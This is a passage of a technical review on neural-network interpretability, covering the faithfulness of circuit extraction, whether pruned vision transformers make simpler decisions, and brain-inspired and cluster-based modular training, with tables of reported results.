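Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict. It can also be too lenient, because a wrong description can pass if the replacements help on some prompts as much as they hurt on others. Checking the loss on each prompt, as well as the average, would help catch this.

Drori also tried a simpler measure, ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when each was switched off alone. The circuits contained few of the top 20 nodes. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only keep later activations within their normal range, so Drori does not consider this measure reliable either.

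### Switching off the worst possible subset

One reply to Drori's post proposes changing which nodes the test switches off. Standard extraction switches off everything outside the circuit at once, which lets the search rely on errors cancelling out. The alternative is to switch off only some of the outside nodes, chosen either at random or by an adversary that tries to make the circuit fail. For a circuit C, the adversary looks for

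worst loss = max over S of loss(C and S on, everything else off)

where S can be any set of nodes outside the circuit. In the first example, a circuit containing only Q now fails, because the adversary can leave R on and switch P off, for a total of zero. A circuit containing P and Q passes. Its total is 1 with R on and 3 with R off.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the adversary uses gradient ascent, adjusting its choices to raise the loss. It has to make the same choices for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in single prompts. According to the reply, this method also removes the need to freeze the normalisation scales.

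Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested the idea on a dense language model with 67 million parameters. Their circuits consist of simple pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons. In "The princess lost her crown", they searched for the pieces that predict "her". An ordinary search kept six pieces, while a search with random and adversarial ablation kept 150. The table shows the probability of "her", which was 58.6% in the full model.

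| What happens to the other pieces | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Weakened at random | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Weakened by an adversary | Under 0.05% | 44.3% |

The small circuit looks excellent under random ablation, but the adversary exposes a problem, so the choice between the two versions of the proposal matters. The first row already shows a sign of the problem, since the circuit is much more confident than the full model. The six pieces are still informative, because they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They raise the score of "her", but they don't include the parts of the model that lower the scores of competing words.

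A second example resembles the missing attention pattern in Drori's pronoun circuit. After "< u , v", the dense model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. When Braun and colleagues removed a few attention pieces in layer 1 from the dense model, this fell to 1.5%. Removing the same pieces from the circuit, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at about 100%. With adversarial ablation, it fell to 2.1%, close to the dense model's 1.5%.

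Braun and colleagues believe the problem affects much of the research on finding subnetworks. But their remedy makes circuits much harder to read. Even a circuit with 150 pieces for one word in one prompt does not fully withstand the adversary, and the researchers did not try to understand all the pieces.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed, but leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes models easier to understand. Some evidence that it does comes from tests that don't rely on circuit extraction. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one weight at a time with the rest of the model running, so no search could combine ablations to produce the right answer, and they still found more interpretable weights in sparse models. The bracket circuit also led to a correct prediction that the full model would fail on long lists.

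The comparison of circuit sizes is more open to doubt. Gao and colleagues used the same search on sparse and dense models, so both sets of circuits may be too small. If a dense model's many connections give the search more ways to build shortcuts, the dense circuits could grow more than the sparse ones under a stricter test, widening the 16-fold gap. The gap could instead narrow if the sparse circuits leave out more of what their models compute. Drori proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, then comparing sparse and dense models again.

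## Do pruned vision transformers make simpler decisions?

Pruned vision transformers have fewer connections, but there is little evidence so far that they make simpler decisions. The most thorough test is Zhang's, which first appeared in March 2026 and was heavily revised by November. In the November version, pruned models need slightly more nodes than the original model to recognise a class of object. Their neurons, features and heat maps change, but often no more than those of an unpruned model after the same fine-tuning.

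A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information from the patches, and the model uses it to score the possible labels. Zhang studied two such models, DeiT-III and DeiT-B, which sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the models' weights, mostly with the pruning method Wanda, then retrained them for two passes through the training data, either on the correct labels or by distillation. Zhang then used a set of tests called IMPACT to compare the pruned models with the originals at several levels, from single neurons to whole decisions.

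### A dense model with the same extra training

A pruned model has fewer weights than the original and has also had more training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy of DeiT-III the same fine-tuning on labels. The table shows how far each model's predictions moved from the original's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

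| Model | Distance from original | Same top answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100% | 78% |
| Unpruned, fine-tuned on labels | 0.75 | 90.0% | 89% |
| 70% sparse, labels | 0.72 | 87.8% | 86% |
| 70% sparse, distillation | 0.15 | 90.7% | 75% |
| 90% sparse, labels | 1.46 | 65.1% | 59% |
| 90% sparse, distillation | 1.03 | 67.0% | 52% |

Fine-tuning alone changed the predictions as much as pruning and fine-tuning together. It also accounts for about two-thirds of the accuracy lost at 70% sparsity. The original model classified 83.7% of photographs correctly, the fine-tuned copy 81.6%, and the 70% sparse model 80.4%. Without the fine-tuned copy as a control, the whole 3.3-point drop would seem to come from pruning.

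Distilled models don't need a separate control, because distilling the original model into itself would barely change it. At 90% sparsity, accuracy after training on labels fell to 61.5% with Wanda and 55.2% with magnitude pruning. The 70% sparse models are therefore the fairer test of whether pruned models that still perform well make simpler decisions.

### Making the circuits comparable

For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that could make one yes-or-no decision, such as whether a photograph shows an American alligator. Zhang counts 74,160 nodes in DeiT-III, most of them single channels or MLP neurons. The rest are the queries, keys and values of whole attention heads. The search resembles that of Gao and colleagues, with mean ablation for nodes outside the circuit, but it has several safeguards against circuits that the full model doesn't use.

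The alligator circuit has to reproduce the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, because circuits trained on the correct labels can learn rules that the model never follows. Zhang searched the dense model for circuits that raised one class's score on photographs of an unrelated class. The resulting circuits used 19.0% of the nodes and were right on 92.9% of new images. In a 90% sparse model, circuits trained on the correct labels recognised their class better than the model did, at 90.4% against 82.6%.

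The second safeguard deals with the normalisation loophole, through which a few nodes can stand in for many. In each normalisation layer, the circuit divides by

max(s_full, s_circuit)

where s_full is the scale in the full model on the same image and s_circuit is the scale in the circuit. The circuit can then never amplify its signals more than the full model would. Simply using s_full everywhere made training unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

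The circuits also have to be equally faithful before their sizes mean much. Raw agreement with the full model is a poor yardstick. Suppose the original answers "alligator" on 45 of 100 test images and a damaged model does so on only 25. A useless circuit that always answers no agrees with the original on 55 images and with the damaged model on 75. Zhang instead used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

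κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useless circuit scores zero in both cases. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ that any model's circuit reached and trimmed the other circuits to match it. The average κ was 0.69, or about 85% agreement if the model and the circuit each output yes half the time.

Even the order of the training images affected the measured circuit size. When the search processed all the alligator images first, circuits in the distilled 90% sparse model came out 6.1 percentage points larger than in the original model. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.5 points.

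### Slightly more nodes, far fewer weights

With these safeguards, the average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.8% in the pruned models retrained on labels. In the distilled models, it contained 15.6% at 70% sparsity and 15.9% at 90%. These differences are small but statistically clear. Magnitude pruning enlarged circuits more than Wanda did, adding about 2.1 percentage points at 70% sparsity. In DeiT-B, which Zhang tested on 20 classes, 70% pruning with Wanda added 1.6 points, and circuits shrank for only two classes.

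Deciding whether a photograph shows an alligator takes roughly 11,000 nodes. The true number may be lower, because circuits trained with a stronger penalty on nodes reached the same κ with about half as many. Choosing the best of three penalties for each model reduced the dense-model circuits to 9.2% of the nodes. The pruned-model circuits were still larger on average, but the difference was clear only at 90% sparsity.

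*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) gives another reason to distrust absolute circuit sizes. Its search found class circuits in a dense vision transformer that kept fewer than 10% of the edges and nearly all of the accuracy. These circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from the best earlier method in the comparison. Changing the search method can therefore change circuit size by far more than the difference between Zhang's dense and pruned models.

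The comparison also depends on the normalisation safeguard. Without it, the distilled models' circuits looked smaller than the dense models', by 0.2 points at 70% sparsity and 2.3 points at 90%, but neither difference was statistically clear. The safest reading is that pruning did not noticeably shrink the circuits. The evidence that it enlarged them is weaker.

By number of weights, however, the pruned circuit is about three times smaller than the dense one. A dense circuit holds 22.8% of the model's weights, while at 70% sparsity a pruned circuit holds about 24% of the remaining 30%, or about 7% of the original number. Random deletion would shrink any circuit about as much, so the pruned circuit has lost no larger a share of its weights than the whole model.

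### What the first version reported

The March version of Zhang's study covered only DeiT-III and had no fine-tuned dense model for comparison. It reported that class circuits shrank 2.5-fold at 70% sparsity, from 32.4% of the original edges to 12.9%. Random deletion would have left 9.7%. The share of nodes rose from 29.0% to 41.6%, which already suggested that having fewer edges did not make decisions simpler.

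That version also gave each circuit a quality score that was supposed to combine its accuracy with the share of nodes removed. The published score rose from 0.602 for the dense model to 0.780 for the pruned one, but these values match a calculation that uses edges instead of nodes. With nodes, the score falls from 0.63 to 0.52.

Zhang originally explained the extra nodes as "representation spreading", meaning that each neuron could do less after pruning, so the model spread its work over more of them. The November version tested this by trying to recognise each class from a handful of neurons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight neurons in the early layers separated a class from the rest with a score of 0.880 at 70% sparsity, compared with 0.884 in the fine-tuned dense model. Scores in the later layers did not change. There was therefore no sign of spreading at 70% sparsity,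 though the early layers lost some information at 90%.

The revision kept the conclusion that pruned models are no simpler but changed the evidence for it. The rise in nodes shrank from 12.6 points to less than one once Zhang compared circuits that were equally faithful to their own models and added other safeguards.

### Cleaner groups of weights

Pruning did make the weights more modular. Zhang divided each MLP layer into 12 groups, as Filan and colleagues had done, and measured how much less connection strength crossed between groups than in shuffled copies. This modularity gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Averaged over the 12 groups, the gap is roughly 2, 5 and 9 percentage points of a group's connection strength. Fine-tuning alone left the gap at 0.27, so pruning caused the increase.

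Most of the change comes from the positions of the zeros. When only the surviving weights in the comparison copies were shuffled and the zeros were left in place, the gap stayed at about 0.33 from 10% to 70% sparsity and rose to 0.48 only at 90%. Wanda seems to remove weights in a pattern that separates the groups, without the remaining weights forming cleaner modules.

If the groups had distinct functions, pruning might make circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of wolf, overlap more with each other than with circuits for vehicles. Related classes already shared slightly more nodes than unrelated ones in the original model, and pruning hardly changed the difference. The groups are therefore a real property of the weights, but there is no evidence yet that a person could study one group to understand one kind of decision.

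### Neurons, features and heat maps

The finer measures show why the fine-tuned dense model matters. The table compares it with the original model and the 70% sparse model whose recovery training used labels.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned, unpruned | 70% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a neuron separates its class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Spread of a neuron's response over classes (lower is more specific) | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
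| Variation explained by a sparse autoencoder | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Heat map insertion score (higher is better) | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |
| Heat map deletion score (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.180 |

The middle column shows that fine-tuning made DeiT-III's neurons less selective, and that pruning then reversed a little of this. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the loss of selectivity to pruning. In DeiT-B, pruning did make neurons less selective, so the direction of its effect differs between the two models. Fine-tuning DeiT-III with a tenth of the learning rate lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points but still changed neuron selectivity much more than pruning did.

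The method used to score neurons can also mislead. Some neurons help identify a class by switching off when it appears. The first version scored these neurons below 0.5, which is worse than chance. On that scale, fine-tuning appeared to improve the average neuron, from 0.351 to 0.458, although its score had moved closer to chance. The newer measure gives equal credit to neurons that switch on and neurons that switch off.

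To compare the models' features, Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on the CLS token in the last layer. The features of the 70% sparse model separated classes less well than those of the fine-tuned dense model, but the difference was about as large as the effect of fine-tuning. The autoencoders were a weak tool because 68% to 86% of their features never became active. They also reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately, so some of the difference may come from the autoencoders.

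The heat maps mark the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. To get the insertion score, Zhang started with a blank image, added pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, and averaged the model's confidence across the steps. A more confident model gets a higher score even if its heat map is no better. Fine-tuning raised confidence from 78% to 89%, which also raised the insertion score. Divided by confidence, the scores were 0.770 for the original model, 0.790 after fine-tuning and 0.766 after pruning. The March version attributed a modest improvement in heat maps to light pruning, but that improvement now looks like an effect of fine-tuning.

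The deletion score measures how quickly a model loses confidence as pixels are removed, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and lower is better. Pruning improved it from 0.210 to 0.180. But pruned models also lose confidence faster when pixels are removed in random order, where the score fell from 0.385 to 0.317. The heat map's advantage over random order therefore shrank from 0.175 to 0.137, which suggests that the better raw score reflects a more fragile model rather than a better explanation.

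Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, instead measured how much of a heat map falls on the object in the photograph. In the vision transformer ViT-B/32, scores for one kind of heat map generally fell as sparsity rose, while the model's attention maps stayed stable. No level of sparsity improved both accuracy and heat maps in this model, but two convolutional networks had such a "sweet spot", at 15% and 25.8% sparsity. However, the pruned networks had extra rounds of training, so these gains might also shrink when compared with a dense network given the same training.

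At extreme sparsity, whether a heat map works can depend on the pruning method. On medical images, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that SNIP pruning usually kept heat maps centred on the lesion at 95% sparsity, while magnitude and random pruning often did not. Magnitude pruning left the activations fairly intact, but the gradients almost vanished. The heat maps failed because they weight activations by gradients.

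### Putting the deleted weights back

If class circuits are real, pruning should harm predictions for a class by deleting weights inside its circuit. Zhang tested this on models pruned to 70% without recovery. For the alligator class, Zhang took the circuit found in the original model, identified deleted weights that had joined two of its nodes, and restored many of them to their old values. Zhang then measured how much of the lost probability for "alligator" returned on photographs of alligators.

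Across the 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda, raising average accuracy on these classes from 70% to 84%. As controls, Zhang restored weights in the circuits of other classes, between randomly chosen nodes, or outside the circuit but with similar Wanda scores. None of these controls undid more than 42% of the damage. Restoring other classes' circuits helped more than restoring weights between random nodes, as expected if circuits share some of their parts.

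A stricter version of the test restored the same number of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and score. Restoring the weights inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside, and it undid more of the damage in every class. In DeiT-B, the figures were 79% and 13%.

The circuits also did better than simpler ways of choosing weights for a class. Zhang drew the circuit's weights again for this comparison, so the first row differs slightly from the main result.

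| Weights restored | Damage undone, Wanda | Damage undone, magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| In the class's own circuit | 95% | 82% |
| Highest Wanda scores on images of the class | 65% | 55% |
| Largest estimated effect on the class in the original model | 39% | 66% |

This is good evidence that the search finds parts the full model relies on, which the extraction tests on small language models could not establish. The circuits are still not readable, because the restored weights, though only 3.6% of those in the model's main layers, number about three million.

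### Some classes lose more than others

A small drop in average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each level of sparsity to separate real changes from differences between training runs. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than average accuracy did.

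| Sparsity | Average accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The significance threshold would produce about 50 affected classes by chance, so the result at 30% sparsity means little. The pattern is clear at 90% sparsity. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

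Hooker and colleagues also identified images that the pruned networks usually classified differently from the unpruned ones. People judged that 44% of these images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, again compared with 9%. Many of the images affected by pruning were therefore already difficult to classify.

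Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, traced the uneven damage from pruning to two properties of a group of images: the size of its gradients and its distance from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. A small disturbance is enough to make the network misclassify images close to the boundary.

Zhang added circuit size to this list. At 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy. After recovery on labels, the rank correlation was 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning. Gradient size, the best of the older predictors, reached 0.37 and 0.38. Because larger circuits might belong to harder classes, Zhang controlled for each class's original accuracy as well as the older predictors, and the link remained.

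Circuit size is less useful for forecasting. When Zhang predicted the losses of classes left out of the calculation, adding circuit size clearly improved the predictions for magnitude pruning but not for Wanda. Damage to individual classes is also hard to measure at 70% sparsity, because each class had only 50 test images and fine-tuning without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as pruning did.

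### Vision transformers trained sparse from scratch

All of these models were dense when they learned their task. In *Chasing Sparsity in Vision Transformers*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers that were sparse from the first step. Their method, SViTE, starts with random connections and replaces some of them using RigL's rule every 7,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the model.

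| Model | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Sparse from scratch, 60% sparsity | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Gradual pruning, 60% sparsity | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| Smaller dense model with about half the weights | 73.9% | 78.6% |

The sparse models needed 600 passes through the training data but lost only half a percentage point of accuracy. Chen and colleagues wanted to save memory and computation, and did not test whether the models were easier to understand. They published pictures of the attention patterns, in which the sparse model seemed to use fewer heads than the dense one. Nobody seems to have followed up by searching for circuits or measuring the neurons.

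The closest evidence comes from smaller convolutional networks. *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (2019) measured how much of each channel's activity came from a single class in a set of ten. In three kinds of network, sparse versions with just enough weights to match dense accuracy had less specialised channels than dense versions, especially in later layers. This goes against the expectation that sparse training gives each class its own channels. A channel that serves several classes may still be interpretable, though, because a feature such as a wheel is useful for recognising both cars and trucks.

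### Can training do what pruning cannot?

Zhang hypothesises that a model trained with few connections can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes connections after the computation is organised. This would reconcile the vision results with the much smaller circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse language models.

In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) rewarded networks during training for forming separate clusters. The networks formed smaller circuits, which gives some support to the idea that training can reorganise a computation in a way that pruning did not in Zhang's models. But the clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks, so a network can have smaller circuits without a clearer division of tasks between its parts.

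The contrast between vision and language is weak evidence by itself, because the experiments differ in much more than when the weights were set to zero. A neuron with 768 inputs keeps about 230 of them at 70% sparsity and 77 at 90%, while neurons in the sparsest language models have only a few. Closing a quotation in Python is also a simpler task than distinguishing an alligator from 999 other classes.

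Zhang's models had only two passes through the data to adapt, at a low learning rate, and could not regain deleted connections. Longer retraining might have reorganised the models. Frankle and Bau's results make this less likely, since their pruned image networks relearned most of the task and gained no recognisable units, but Frankle and Bau did not look for circuits.

A direct test would compare two equal groups of models with the same architecture, dataset, sparsity and amount of training. One group would be sparse throughout training, and the other would start dense and be pruned afterwards. Chen and colleagues' method already produces accurate models at 60% sparsity, so training the first group is feasible. Zhang's pruned models at 70% would be a natural starting point for the second.

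## What does brain-inspired training add?

Brain-inspired training makes some small networks much easier to draw and follow, and it can shrink their circuits. There is little evidence that it gives the parts of a network clearer functions. Researchers have scaled another brain-inspired method, Cannistraci-Hebb training, to language models with a billion parameters, but their goal was to reduce computation, and they did not test interpretability.

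*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections. The idea comes from the brain, where a connection between distant neurons takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so it is more efficient to keep neurons that work together close together. Ordinary training doesn't favor placing related neurons side by side, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties on its weights.

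### A price on long connections

BIMT spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line and stacks the lines. If x and x′ are the positions of two neurons in neighbouring layers, measured from 0 to 1, the connection between them has length

d = A·|x − x′| + y*

where A is the width of the layers and y* is the gap between them. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ( Σ d·|w| + Σ y*·|b| )

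over all weights w and biases b, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If A is zero, every connection has the same length, and the penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularisation, which charges for the total absolute size of the weights. If A is 2 and y* is 0.5, a connection across the whole layer has length 2.5 and a straight one has length 0.5, so the long connection is pushed towards zero five times as hard.

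Unlike a penalty on the number of nonzero weights (L0), this penalty gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. But it tends to make weights very small instead of exactly zero.

Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that the network needs. Every 200 steps, BIMT therefore looks for pairs of neurons in the same layer that should swap positions. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so the network's output stays the same and only the connection lengths change.

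Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of their layer. Input 1 feeds neuron P, which is at the far end of the next layer, and input 2 feeds neuron Q, which is also at the far end from its input. Both neurons feed one output in the middle. With A at 2 and y* at 0.5, swapping P and Q has this effect:

| Connection | Weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
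| Input 1 to P | 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Input 2 to Q | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P to output | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Q to output | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 10.5 | | 4.5 |

To get there by gradient descent, the network would have to weaken its long connections while building up short ones, and its predictions could get worse on the way.

A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, too many to try. BIMT instead picks the k neurons in each layer with the largest total weights and tests swapping each with the other neurons in its layer. For L layers of n neurons, this takes O(nkL) computations. With three layers of 100 neurons and k = 30, that means about 9,000 swaps.

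Swaps are more restricted in a transformer. Neurons inside an attention head can swap only with others in the same head, although whole heads can also swap. All layers that read from the residual stream must use the same channel order. Liu and colleagues also removed the LayerNorm layers, which work against sparsity. The OpenAI recipe uses RMSNorm instead.

### What BIMT found, and what it cost

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on eight small problems. Most runs took minutes on a laptop processor.

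| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared terms | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with an intermediate step | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
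| Linear regression in a transformer | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

They describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair in absolute terms, but the loss on one formula rose about elevenfold, and the digit classifier made a third more mistakes.

The formulas show the method at its best. One network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and it split into two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed. Another had to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). It had one active neuron in its third layer, whose activation closely followed the quantity under the square root. The networks were small enough for Liu and colleagues to write down how they worked. For example, one network approximated a square as

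x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84·σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula gives about 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, so it describes a rough approximation of squaring that the network learned.

Addition modulo 59 wraps around like hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The trained network had three separate branches, two that arranged the numbers in circles and one that arranged them in a bow tie. Removing one branch at a time cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%. Each branch therefore seems to supply partial evidence, which the network adds up. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each branch could usually find the answer alone, removing one should do little harm.

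### Seeing a structure and measuring it

Much of the case for BIMT rests on drawings of the networks, and these make the networks look sparser than they are. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer, and most of the lines are too thin to see. A hundred weights at 1% of the maximum would be almost invisible, yet together they could have as much influence as the largest weight.

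Part of the improvement is just a tidier layout. A swap makes a drawing of the network easier to read without changing what the network computes at that moment, though it affects later training by changing which weights are penalized most.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested sparsity more directly. They trained networks on one formula in five ways, deleted the smallest weights, and compared the loss at each number of remaining weights. BIMT did better than L1 regularisation alone, but the length penalty without swaps did as well as BIMT. The swaps therefore made the network neater without reducing the number of weights it needed.

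Some of the interpretations are also better supported than others. For the crescents, BIMT left six useful hidden neurons. Deleting any of the visible weights changed the boundary between the two classes, which is good evidence that every visible weight matters.

The permutation task shows the risk of reading too much into a drawing of a network. The task involves the 24 ways of ordering four objects, which can be represented by 3 × 3 matrices. The network had nine active embedding neurons, as many as such a matrix has entries, and one of them clearly separated even permutations from odd ones. But the best linear match between the nine neurons and the standard matrices left 56% of the squared values unexplained, so the network did not use the standard representation in any simple form.

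The same problem appears in the transformer, whose task was to infer the multiplier w in y = wx from one example of x and y, then apply it to a new x. The drawing makes the active neurons easy to see, but no single neuron determines w. Pairs of neurons encode it nonlinearly, so a reader can find the relevant neurons and still struggle to understand them.

Even a correct diagram may describe only one training run. In the addition task, randomly changing the starting weights by about one part in a million noticeably altered the connections in the later layers, though the overall branching shape remained.

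### A test with automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) replaced visual inspection with an automatic search. Nainani trained a multilayer perceptron on handwritten digits in five ways and looked for the neurons that detect circles or straight lines.

For circles, the search uses activation patching with an image of an 8 and an image of a 3, which has a similar shape but no closed loops. If copying a neuron's activation from the 8 to the 3 moves the output closer to the output for the 8, the neuron probably helps detect circles. The search keeps the k best neurons in each layer. For lines, it uses pairs such as 4 and 9. Nainani repeated each measurement on 50 samples of 500 images.

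| Training | Output difference, circles | Output difference, lines | Edges kept, circles | Edges kept, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| L1 with length penalty | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% | 1.6% |

A smaller output difference means the circuit's output is closer to the original network's. BIMT has the best average in every column, with about a third as many edges as L1 alone. Most of that reduction comes from the length penalty. On straight lines, the output differences for BIMT and L1 are too close to distinguish, given an uncertainty of about 0.3 in each.

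It is harder to say how much of this is a gain in interpretability. Nainani notes that a network that is already sparse produces sparser circuits. The search keeps a chosen number of neurons, so it can't show whether BIMT concentrates a task in fewer neurons. The output difference also isn't adjusted for the size of each network's outputs, so a network with smaller outputs could score better without having a better circuit.

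The reported gain in speed is too small to matter. Finding the circle circuit took 93.8 seconds with BIMT and 95.4 seconds without any penalty, a difference of 1.7%. The finished BIMT network also took 1.7% longer to classify images than the L1 network, even though the two have the same design and neither performs swaps after training. Differences of this size may be random variation in run time.

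Training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory and far more time. Since the length penalty gives most of the reduction in edges, it may be the better choice for larger networks. The study covers only one dataset and one kind of network. Nainani also warns that BIMT could compress a network so much that most of its neurons respond to unrelated things, but neither BIMT study tested for this.

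### Rewarding clusters directly

Neurons don't need positions in space to form groups. Filan and colleagues had already made multilayer perceptrons more clustered, with little loss of accuracy, by adding a penalty or by starting from clustered weights. Golechha and colleagues reward clustering with a simple measure:

C = (sum of w² inside clusters) / (sum of all w²)

They subtract λC from the loss, so training favours weights that stay inside a cluster. In most experiments they divided each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons before training. Choosing the clusters more carefully gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training. Fixing the blocks in advance avoids swapping, because the network learns to fit its computation into them.

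With random weights, C is about 1/k for k clusters. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raised C only from 0.5 to 0.6 for two clusters, even when an algorithm chose the clusters. A one-layer transformer trained with the reward solved modular addition, and every component separated completely into clusters.

The reward also made circuits smaller. In the CIFAR-10 network, circuits for the ten classes had on average 61% more parameters without the reward, so it shrank them by roughly 38%. The reward applied to only 1,024 connections between clusters, out of 271,424 parameters in the network. Deleting all of them would have shrunk the network by less than 0.4%, so the rest of the network must have reorganised.

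Golechha and colleagues tested each cluster by running the network with only that cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. One cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the network failed on trucks without it. But clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in classes. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model, on chemistry questions. Its clusters hardly specialised with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse.

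Golechha and colleagues conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest that the clusters may be the wrong size, or that the network may not divide its work into the tasks they looked for. Both are possible, but clusters can also have a high C and still exchange plenty of information. A hundred connections of 0.1 between clusters affect C only as much as one connection of 1, although their combined effect can be ten times as large.

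A newer method, described in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), makes groups of neurons compete and sends each input to only a few groups. The paper reports near-normal accuracy on two image datasets and finds that group activity correlates with the class of the image. This correlation can show when a group is active, but not what it computes.

### How separate do modules have to be?

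In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network of two 25-neuron modules for a task with an obvious division of labour. Each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the two digits, and the choice depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

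The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules. They measured how separate the modules were with a standard score, Q, which for this network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

The maximum is 0.5, when the modules have no connections between them. The researchers then measured specialisation by training a small network to read each digit from a module's activations, by switching off one module at a time, and by checking how strongly a module's activity depended on each digit.

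All three measures rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. Specialisation was still weak above 0.4, a level that usually counts as highly modular. The formula helps to explain why. At Q = 0.4, p is about 0.11, so there are about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is plenty to carry a single bit. Reducing these to one connection in each direction raises Q only to 0.498.

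Other kinds of scarcity also mattered. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then helped to predict the other.

Specialisation could also change while the network was running. In some versions, a module specialised in its own digit at first but lost much of this specialisation as soon as the modules exchanged information. A description of what a module does at one step could therefore be wrong at the next.

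These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman point out that larger networks or other measures of modularity might give different results. But their results could explain why Golechha and colleagues found clusters without extra specialisation, and they are consistent with the argument for extremely sparse weights. Reducing the connections between modules may do little until so few remain that they limit what the modules can share.

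### Growing connections by their neighbours

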